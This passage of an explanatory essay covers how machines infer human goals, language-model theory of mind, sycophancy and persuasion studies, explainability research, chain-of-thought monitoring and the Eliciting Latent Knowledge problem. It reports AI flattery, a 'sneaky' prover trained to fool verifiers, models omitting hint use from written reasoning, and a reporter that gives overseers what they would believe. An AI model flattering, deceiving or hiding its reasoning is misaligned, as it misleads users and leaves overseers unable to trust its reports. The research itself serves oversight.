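Suppose the agent in the folder example starts with a 60 per cent probability that the programmer means "delete everything old" and 40 per cent that she means "delete only the logs". Then she opens one of the recordings. The agent estimates that she would do this 30 per cent of the time if she wanted only the logs gone, and 5 per cent of the time if she wanted everything old gone. Multiplying these estimates by the starting probabilities gives 0.12 and 0.03, so the probability of "only the logs" rises from 40 to 80 per cent. This result depends heavily on the two estimates, which are assumptions about how she behaves.

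Researchers usually assume that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals, but don't always choose the best action. In a common version of this assumption, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is how well the action serves the person's goal and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. If two actions have *Q* values of 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99 per cent at β = 5. A machine that sets β too high will treat the person's mistakes as deliberate choices.

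### A game in which only the person knows the goal

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers from someone's behaviour what that person is trying to maximise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two problems with using it to align a robot with a person. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for her. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising her reward. Second, the method assumes she acts as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. The robot would learn more if she showed it where the spare coffee is and it asked her about the button with the steam symbol.

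Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a reward function that depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants;
- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

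At the start, the human learns θ but the robot does not. At each step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward.

This shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example, she makes two items (paperclips, staples or one of each) while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples, but not how slight the preference is, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

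The robot has a similar reason to ask questions. It shares her reward, so its ignorance of θ lowers the reward for both of them, and a question is worth asking whenever the answer would improve its choices enough to outweigh the interruption. Teaching and asking both follow from the shared reward, so nobody has to program them as separate goals.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot learned more from routes designed to teach than from routes that simply earned the most reward. However, an algorithm played the human's part. The theory also describes the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed strategy.

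In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) made the human more realistic by having her choose noisily, according to the exp(β*Q*) rule. Here *Q* includes the effect of her action on the robot's belief, so she is "pedagogic": she favours actions that inform the robot when this helps the task. The robot is "pragmatic", meaning that it interprets her actions with this in mind. What an action conveys depends on how the robot interprets it, and the right interpretation depends on why she chose it, so Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of strategies that fit each other.

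In a simulated kitchen, the human wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A robot that assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe can't work out what she wants. The pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, and switches to soup. With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. At β = 1, when the human was very erratic, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent.

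Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later greatly reduced the computation needed to solve such games. In the solutions to larger problems, the human again taught the robot. But the people in Fisac's kitchen were simulations that behaved as the robot assumed. Even when people do behave that way, more than one pair of strategies may work. For example, if a blue button can mean "fetch the blue object" or, by a perverse but consistent convention, "fetch the red one", the person and the robot may settle on different conventions.

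### When the machine is wrong about the speaker

Language raises the same problem. Davey (2017), in *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want*, interviewed the computer scientist Long Ouyang, who gave people the examples A, AAA and AAAAA and asked for the rule. People tend to say "an odd number of As", because they assume the experimenter left out AA and AAAA on purpose. A program that only checks whether the examples fit might settle on "anything with an A in it".

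A smaller case shows how much this assumption matters. A speaker has one of two equally likely goals, A or B. Signal *x* fits both goals, and signal *y* fits only B. The speaker sends *x*. If her goal is A, she had to send *x*, so the machine's conclusion depends on how often it thinks she would send *x* if her goal were B.

| Machine's assumption about a speaker with goal B | Chance that she sends *x* | Probability of A after one *x* | After three |
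|---|---|---|---|
| None; it takes *x* at face value | counted as 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| She picks at random among signals that fit | 1/2 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| She deliberately uses *y* two times in three | 1/3 | 3/4 | 27/28 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, which gives goal A a weight of 1 × 1/2 and goal B a weight of 1/3 × 1/2, a ratio of three to one. The figure of two in three comes from assuming that a speaker with goal B uses each signal in proportion to the belief in B it would produce in a listener who takes signals at face value. For that listener, *x* leaves the probability of B at 1/2 and *y* raises it to 1, so the speaker sends *y* twice as often as *x*.

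Now suppose that the speaker picks at random. The correct probability is 2/3, so the machine that assumes a deliberate speaker is overconfident at 3/4. The discrepancy matters more as signals accumulate. After three independent signals, the machine puts its chance of being wrong at one in 28, when it is actually one in nine. If its designers told it to check with the speaker whenever it was less than 70 per cent sure, it would check at 2/3 but go ahead at 3/4, so its mistake about her would prevent the question that could have corrected it. The machine that takes *x* at face value learns nothing however often she sends *x*, so it keeps asking.

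Each side's model must therefore match how the other behaves. A more elaborate model of the speaker helps only if she behaves as it assumes. She also needs to know how the machine interprets her, because leaving out *y* as a hint works only if the machine takes the omission into account.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to treat a person who is just getting on with the task as a teacher, or to treat a teacher as someone just getting on with the task. Their "literal" robot corresponds to the middle row of the table. They proved that, in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The literal robot is already the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't help. If the human starts teaching the literal robot, the pair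 does at least as well as before, because their model defines teaching that way.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or dangerous. Some of these people knew that a learner would see their route. The literal robot inferred the safe colours better than the pedagogic robot did from people who weren't teaching. More surprisingly, it also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. They acknowledge that this accounts for only part of the gap.

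A more accurate model of people did not fix the pedagogic robot's problem. Milli and Dragan show that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring why. Its predictions may improve for actions that only one goal could explain, where the machine could already infer the goal, and get worse for ambiguous actions. This is one experiment with coloured tiles, so it doesn't settle how an assistant should interpret what its users do. But it suggests that a designer who is unsure whether users are deliberately hinting at their goals should have the machine read less into their actions.

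### What language models can do

If a language model forms a model of its users, it learned to do so in training, since nobody writes priors and likelihoods into it. Researchers have to test whether it does. The argument over this began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tests like the story of the moved object. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks by hand, so that the models could not have memorised them. Tomer Ullman then made small changes that removed the character's false belief, and GPT-3.5 often answered as if the character still held it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on another test.

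By 2025 the evidence was mixed. In *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Hieu Minh Nguyen surveyed studies in which GPT-4 matched children aged seven to ten, or adults on some tasks, and others in which simple changes to the tasks made language models fail. Some researchers had also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity and could use them to identify what a character in a story believed. When they altered that activity, the model's answers about beliefs changed too. This is better evidence than a test score that the model was using a representation of beliefs.

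A model can also fail such a test because it loses track of the story. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, separated the two problems by having a language model translate each story into a list of actions. A conventional program then checked the actions against fixed rules and recorded where everything was and who had seen or heard what. When GPT-4o answered from this record, its score rose from 61 to 88 per cent on a test about household activities, where people score 82.5 per cent. On a test with several characters, its score rose from 42 to 89 per cent, compared with 93.5 per cent for people. On a third test, about conversations that some characters partly miss, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 41 per cent unaided and 79 per cent with the record, compared with 87.5 per cent for people.

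Yi and colleagues conclude that models fail the tests mostly because they don't reliably track who has seen what, and less because they reason poorly about beliefs. This seems a little generous to the models. Tracking who has seen what is a large part of knowing what people believe, and the researchers wrote the rules for it themselves. Of the 40 remaining GPT-4o errors they examined, 27 were failures to reason about beliefs or hypothetical cases from a correct record.

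In an interactive test, a model has to use its estimate of another party, while in a story test it only has to state one. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play repeated games against computer opponents. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and the computer is an employer who anticipates the player's reactions and chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned significantly less. When the researchers told these three models to predict the employer's move before each choice, all three improved, and GPT-4.1 reached the human level.

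The improvement is not proof of a better model of the opponent, because only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were significantly worse than chance. In the other game, rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and outperformed people. People had only three seconds per move in rock-paper-scissors and four in the inspection game, so the comparison with the models partly reflects speed.

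*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation instead. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must pick the same word without communicating. If one is a baker and the other a sailor, the words might be "flour", "anchor", "salt" and "time". When each knows the other's profession, the sensible choice is "salt", which loosely suits both. When only the baker knows both professions, she should choose "anchor", since the sailor has no reason to think of baking. When neither knows the other's profession, they should ignore their own and choose "time".

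Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in the first two situations. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other 13 models succeeded only 20 to 30 per cent of the time, mainly because the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly all the models failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled, unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage. Most of the other models were small open models, so the results are weak evidence about other developers' best systems.

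The error matters more than the ranking because a model that confuses what it knows with what its partner knows may well leave out what a user needs to hear. None of these three studies paired a model with a person, and stronger models have appeared since, so it is still unknown how often current assistants make this mistake with users.

Language models seem better at working out who a user is. Nguyen's survey cites work in which they accurately inferred an author's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, even from anonymised text. In another study, probes identified such traits from a model's internal activity with near-perfect accuracy, and with 80 per cent accuracy on average in conversations with real people. Accuracy rose as the conversation went on. This is a model of the user in a sense, but control requires a different one, because an agent may know that the programmer is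 about 40 and has a degree but not know which files she wants to keep.

### Flattery and persuasion

An accurate model of a person also makes it easier to tell her what she wants to hear. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with its users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Training on human ratings encourages it because the model is rewarded for answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, the robot is instead rewarded according to what the human actually values. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and said the company had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

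Suppose a user asks whether her business plan will work. If the system says yes to good and bad plans alike, its answer gives her no evidence about her own plan, though she will probably feel encouraged. The flattery also hides any misunderstanding of her plan, because she takes agreement as evidence that the system followed her reasoning and found it sound.

A system that infers how much a user hopes the answer is yes could use this to flatter her, or to put the main risk in the first sentence because she would likely skim past it further down. Which it does depends on what its training rewarded, so flattery is not the fault of its model of the user.

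Persuasion is a more serious worry, because the system may serve somebody else's purpose. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted agreement by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did, and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. In the fourth, either an AI system or a professional fundraiser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more.

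The evidence suggests that the AI systems' advantage came from how much and how fast they wrote, not from reading their audience better. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

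The study does not isolate the effect of modelling the listener, because the researchers told the AI systems to persuade by providing information and did not compare systems that knew something about the listener with systems that didn't. Slowing the AI down also made people feel less understood, by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, but it lowered their ratings of its arguments by nearly twice as much. The results show that a machine can change people's minds without any demonstrated insight into them, a possibility that the title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) states. Finding out whether insight would add anything would take an experiment in which the same system, at the same speed, either had or lacked an accurate profile of each listener.

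The effect should not be exaggerated, because the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers and the donations were small. It also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People could also hardly tell when a persuader was wrong, which is more troubling for anyone who has to supervise a machine. The share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

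### Whether people should want to be understood

An essay in The Conversation argues that we choose what "understanding" means, so we should ask what we would gain by building machines that fit the definition. It concludes that we would gain very little. Bees tell each other where food is, and this works because they don't question each other's motives or sulk. A satnav would be worse if it could argue about the route, and a vacuum cleaner doesn't need to know why someone wants more suction. Anything that can understand us can also misunderstand and resent us. The essay makes one exception, companionship for the elderly, but warns that people may become attached to something that cannot care about them. It recommends improving our understanding of AI instead.

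Much of this is right, but it is an argument against machines with feelings, and a machine doesn't need resentment or jealousy to estimate a goal from an action. According to the essay itself, voice assistants should be as sensitive as possible to the context of our words, which already requires some estimate of what the speaker means.

The essay's vacuum cleaner needs no model of its owner because the button specifies the action completely. Davey repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to pick up as much dirt as possible, so it picks up dirt, drops it and picks it up again. Its owner would welcome a machine that could work out that she wanted a clean floor.

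Nguyen's survey lists the dangers of systems that model people more capably. They could extract private beliefs from innocuous conversation, deceive people in ways tailored to them, or win trust they haven't earned. A person might reasonably prefer an assistant that models her less well and has to ask her more questions. Such an assistant would be enough for many tasks, since it can find out which files to keep without estimating her age or politics, and asking is often safer than guessing.

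Declining to build a model of the user is not enough to avoid these dangers. The language models in the probe study represented their users' traits even though nobody had designed them to. The researchers later designed a dashboard to show users what the model had inferred. The essay's advice to concentrate on understanding the machine is good, but that understanding needs to include what the machine has concluded about its users.

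## How people can understand a machine that knows more than they do

To understand a machine, its users need to know what it has concluded about them and have a mental model of how it reaches its results. Donald Michie, who led early research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, thought that looking inside the machine often wouldn't give them that model. A program can be completely open to inspection and still make no sense to the person inspecting it.

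### The human window

*The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes a chess program that Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented at a conference in Toronto in 1977. It played a single endgame, king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had made the machine work backwards through all four million possible positions and store the right move for each in a table. The side with the queen can win from almost any starting position, and chess masters ordinarily do. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the side with the queen against the program and couldn't win, even after many attempts.

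Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this endgame, because the rook seems to need the king's protection. The program separated them repeatedly and found narrow ways to postpone its defeat. Berliner and Day wanted to know its strategy, but Thompson couldn't tell them, because the only available explanation for any move was that it was in the table.

The table resembles the LOOK-UP program that Chen and colleagues imagined, except that it has no missing entries. It can't fail in an unfamiliar position because it covers every position, so the only difficulty is human understanding. The table contains the right moves, but nothing in it corresponds to the goals, threats and plans that chess masters reason with.

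A look-up program gives people too little information to follow, but a look-ahead program, which calculates everything, gives them too much. It can print every line of play it considered, but the printout may run to a million positions or a hundred million. Michie and Johnston cite an estimate that people make about 18 mental discriminations a second. At one discrimination per position, a person would need more than 15 hours to read a million positions and about nine weeks, without sleep, to read a hundred million.

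Michie and Johnston use the term "human window" for the narrow band between these extremes, where a program uses about as much memory and calculation as a person can. A program's position on this scale doesn't depend on how powerful it is, so people may find a strong program easy to follow even if they find a weak one impossible to follow.

Michie and Johnston were mainly worried about control. Suppose two supervisors are responsible for stepping in if an automated factory or an air defence system malfunctions, and the system does something as puzzling as separating its king and rook in chess. The supervisors can't tell whether the move is brilliant or a fault, and asking the system only gets the same answer again. Michie and Johnston concluded that people must be able to refute a system's decisions as well as examine them.

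Michie and Johnston didn't think a friendlier display would solve the problem. They compared it to giving people in Dover powerful telescopes to see the Eiffel Tower, which the curvature of the earth hides from them. A program would have to hold its knowledge in concepts that people already use, even if it then performed less well. Their model was the rule-based expert system, such as Mycin, which gave medical advice and could explain its conclusions to doctors who asked. Another program diagnosed abdominal pain but didn't explain its conclusions, and doctors used it only because their superiors insisted. For simpler tasks, Michie and Johnston were content with a black box, since a manager has little reason to study how a program drew up a work schedule if the schedule is good.

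Michie and Johnston predicted that if designers carried on as before, the computers of the 1990s would become unusable. That didn't happen, and designers mostly declined to trade performance for transparency. A modern neural network stores its knowledge in billions of numbers and does an enormous amount of arithmetic with them to produce each answer, so it falls outside the window on both memory and calculation. But supervisors face the same difficulty as in 1984, and such networks now do far more than play endgames.

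Muggleton and Michie (1996), in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, proposed building software in two layers to make it transparent while keeping its performance. The lower layer would do the work in whatever way was efficient for the machine. The upper layer would describe the program's purposes and rules, and users could question this description while the program ran. For example, an electronic diary might infer from a few entries that a user has a meeting every Thursday except on public holidays and her children's birthdays, then state the rule in plain English for her to confirm.

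Under this definition, an interaction is intelligible if the concepts the machine uses in it remain logically equivalent to some of the person's concepts. Both sets can grow, so a person may learn new concepts from the machine. The definition doesn't include a way to check that the upper layer accurately describes the lower one. A user can see whether the entries in a diary match the rule, but with a large neural network, most of the difficulty is in making sure that the description matches the process.

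### Teaching as a test of explanation

In 1988 Michie proposed three grades of machine learning as a way to measure whether people had learned from a machine. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as a set of rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the data.

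The highest grade, ultra-strong, lets researchers measure the quality of an explanation. A system that prints a correct rule nobody can apply is a strong learner but not an ultra-strong one. It also matters to compare people who have seen the explanation with people who have seen only the data, because people often improve with practice and the machine shouldn't get credit for that.

Nobody had documented a test of the highest criterion until Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, devised one based on school reading comprehension. People study a short program, then answer questions about it. The program's comprehensibility for a group of people is their average accuracy when they apply it to new cases after a brief look. One example has these rules and facts:

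- X is related to Y by *p* if X is related to some Z by *p1*, and Z is related to Y by *p1*;
- X is related to Y by *p1* if X is the father or the mother of Y;
- John is Mary's father, and Mary is Harry's mother.

The reader must decide whether *p* holds between John and Harry. It does, because *p* means "grandparent" and *p1* means "parent", but the reader has to work out those meanings. A system that learns such rules may form a useful intermediate concept like *p1* without a name for it. In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that both a program's complexity and the presence of these anonymous symbols affected how well people understood it.

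The second experiment tested Michie's highest criterion using Metagol, a system that learns logical rules from examples. People who saw only the examples couldn't work out the concept, a relation between things, but people who received Metagol's definition could apply it correctly. Muggleton and colleagues infer that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to use once stated. A supervisor could therefore understand a machine's result without being able to find it unaided. But Metagol can produce only short logical definitions, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that has no short definition.

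An explanation can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai and colleagues (2020) taught people simple two-player games using rules that a machine had learned. Compared with people who taught themselves, those given rules did significantly better when the rules fell within what the researchers call a "cognitive window", and significantly worse when they fell outside it.

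The order of teaching matters too. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people sometimes understood two tasks better when they learned them in a particular order, and that an explanation of an earlier task could help with a later one. When the concepts became gradually more complex, people rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. A machine that has all the relevant knowledge may therefore still teach badly if it explains things in the wrong order.

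*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations written by language models could teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about. The explanations were not yet good enough. That result is a year old and concerns one kind of task, so it shouldn't count for much against newer models. The testing method is still useful because it compares what people can do after reading the explanations, regardless of how convincing they sounded.

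*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends making ultra-strong learning a central aim for AI systems that do research, partly because language models can give persuasive explanations that misrepresent how they reached a conclusion. Teaching alone doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a machine sorts patients by a method that nobody can follow, then teaches doctors a simpler method that works well. The doctors improve, so the machine passes Michie's test, but they still can't predict when its decisions will differ from those of the simpler method. A test for supervisors should measure how well they predict the machine's decisions as well as how well they perform the task.

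### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The experiments with logical rules dealt with small problems, such as simple two-player games. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find chess ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't have and teach them to grandmasters.

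AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction *v* that gave the preferred positions the higher score:

*v* · *z*(preferred) > *v* · *z*(rejected)

Here *z* is the list of numbers for a position, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Many directions may satisfy this condition, so the method favours those that use few of the numbers. Nobody has to name the concept first, so a direction that separates the two kinds of position may stand for something chess players have no word for.

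Most such directions would be useless to a person, so Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were new and teachable before showing any to the grandmasters. They counted a concept as new if it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. To test whether it was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then checked whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

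Four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in puzzles built around a few concepts. Then they saw AlphaZero's preferred play for those puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching (%) | After teaching (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
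| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

All four grandmasters improved, but each phase had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. The study also had no comparison group. Grandmasters shown AlphaZero's play in randomly chosen positions might have improved as much, perhaps because they had learned to consider moves that look wrong. The study is good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

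The result doesn't quite fit Michie's grades, because he assumed that a machine would need to express its knowledge in symbols before it could teach. The grandmasters learned an idea from AlphaZero through well-chosen examples, and had to put it into words themselves because neither the program nor its developers had done so. Good examples may be enough for experts who already have a rich vocabulary for their subject, but perhaps not for a supervisor who knows less about the subject than a grandmaster knows about chess.

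Schut and colleagues selected only teachable concepts, so their study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on concepts that can't be taught. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that much of a chess network's knowledge is unfamiliar to people. In the network it examined, a different one that plays at grandmaster level, the early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. The deeper layers may still use the human ideas in a form that the researchers' methods missed, but a supervisor who relied on those methods would miss them too.

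### Answers that people can check

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while people ask language models for essays, legal advice and computer programs. One advantage language models have over AlphaZero is that they can write out an argument for a reader to check. It is difficult to make that argument both readable and sound.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that people can follow. They had found that rewarding a strong model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those of a less heavily trained model.

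Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, it earned them for wrong solutions that did so. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution to make it harder to fool, and repeated the process. They reasoned that an argument simple enough for a small model to check would also be simple enough for a hurried person.

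This partly worked. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though no people took part in the training, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The same procedure produced both clearer correct arguments and more deceptive wrong ones, and which kind users get depends on the role the developer deploys. The helpful prover also gained less accuracy than it would have from training on correct answers alone.

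A more basic limitation of the game is that the trainers must already know which answers are right to reward the two roles differently. That is easy in school mathematics, but in a field where the machine knows more than anyone else, there may be nobody to supply the answers. The method might still carry over to problems without known answers, as it carried over from a small model to people, but the 2024 experiment didn't test this. A clear argument also doesn't have to be the one that led the model to its answer, so a reader can verify the result and learn little about the model.

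### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a polished argument, this text seems to show the reasoning as it happens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. The paper's many contributors come from competing AI companies, universities and independent institutes.

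The structure of language models gives people a reason to think that the text a model writes while reasoning is informative. A model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word. To carry out a longer chain of reasoning, it has to write something down and read it back, much as a person uses scratch paper for long division. Some of the reasoning must therefore pass through the text when a task is hard enough, but the text may be incomplete or misleading on easier tasks, where the model doesn't need it.

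In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how complete a model's chain of thought is by giving models questions together with a hint at the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, it mentioned doing so in its chain of thought only about a quarter of the time. This is evidence against treating the text as a full record of the model's reasoning. It does less damage to the argument of Korbak and colleagues, because a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to copy an answer from a hint.

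Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile. Models learned to reason in ordinary language from human text, and further training that rewards only correct results does nothing to keep that language readable. Training them to produce reasoning that looks acceptable may be worse, because it can remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. Developers may also adopt models that reason without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to measure how well monitors can follow their models' reasoning, and to consider the results when deciding how to train models and whether to deploy them.

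The concern was justified, since OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, reports decreased monitorability. OpenAI deserves credit for measuring and disclosing the decline, but that doesn't make the model easier to monitor. Written reasoning can still reveal a problem when it contains the evidence. But as it becomes less informative, the absence of warning signs is less reassuring, so a supervisor shouldn't treat a clean transcript from a newer model as equivalent to one from an older model.

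### Reading what the model doesn't write

Researchers can look in a model's internal activity for things its text leaves out. The usual tool is a probe, like the classifiers that identified users' traits. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models place names and trained probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the resulting activity. The probes also worked for places they hadn't been trained on, so the models had something like a map, learned only from text.

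To train a probe, researchers need to have thought of the question and to know the right answers for a set of examples. Both are easy for latitude but difficult for a concept that people don't have. To find such a concept, researchers need something like the search that Schut and colleagues ran on AlphaZero, and then they have to teach people what they found.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity, without giving their method the right answers. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so if a direction in the model's activity represents truth, the probabilities it gives to "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge isn't safe" should add up to 1. They searched for a direction with this property across many pairs of statements, and the one they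 found often separated true statements from false ones quite accurately.

Features other than truth can also pass this test. If a character called Alice has an opinion about every statement, she agrees with exactly one of each pair, so her opinions pass. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features of a text can pass it. In the paper's experiments, the method sometimes found a character's opinion instead of the truth. Anyone who uses the method has to find out by other means what the direction represents.

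Even a reliable probe provides only narrow information about a model. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that methods for studying a model's internals now work on commercial systems, but that they extract individual features and don't explain decisions. It is valuable for a supervisor to learn that a model represented a bridge as unsafe, but she can't tell whether that affected the model's recommendation unless researchers alter the representation and see whether the recommendation changes.

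### A reporter that says what people would believe

The confusion between truth and Alice's opinion is a small example of a general problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show and uses those predictions to choose its actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may have predicted the theft, but its owners see a diamond on the screen. They want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there.

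They could train a reporter, an extra part of the system that reads its internal activity and answers questions. They would train it on cases where they know the answer, rewarding it for correct answers. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. An honest one translates what the system has represented about the diamond into an answer. The other, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the "human simulator", predicts what a person watching the screen would believe and gives that as its answer.

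When people can check the facts, their beliefs are true, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same rewards. More examples of this kind don't distinguish them. The reporters disagree only in cases like the picture in front of the camera, where the owners are mistaken and most need an honest answer.

Training may favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 50 of them wrong. An honest reporter that gets every case right agrees with 9,950 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator agrees with all 10,000. The trainers would count the honest reporter's 50 disagreements as errors and adjust it to remove them. More careful labelling could reduce the problem, but even perfect labels would only make the two score equally.

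The machine needs a good model of its users to interpret what they mean, and the human simulator needs the same model to predict what they will believe. Improving the machine's understanding of people therefore makes the wrong reporter easier to build as well as the right one.

Training might produce the honest reporter anyway. The system already represents the diamond's location, so reading that off may be simpler than simulating a person's beliefs, and designers could favour simple reporters. Christiano, Cotra and Xu reply that the translation is short if the system's concepts are close to ours, but that if they are very different, it may be more complicated than predicting what a person would say. Designers who favoured simplicity would then get the simulator. The three consider a series of such proposals and look for a case in which each would fail.

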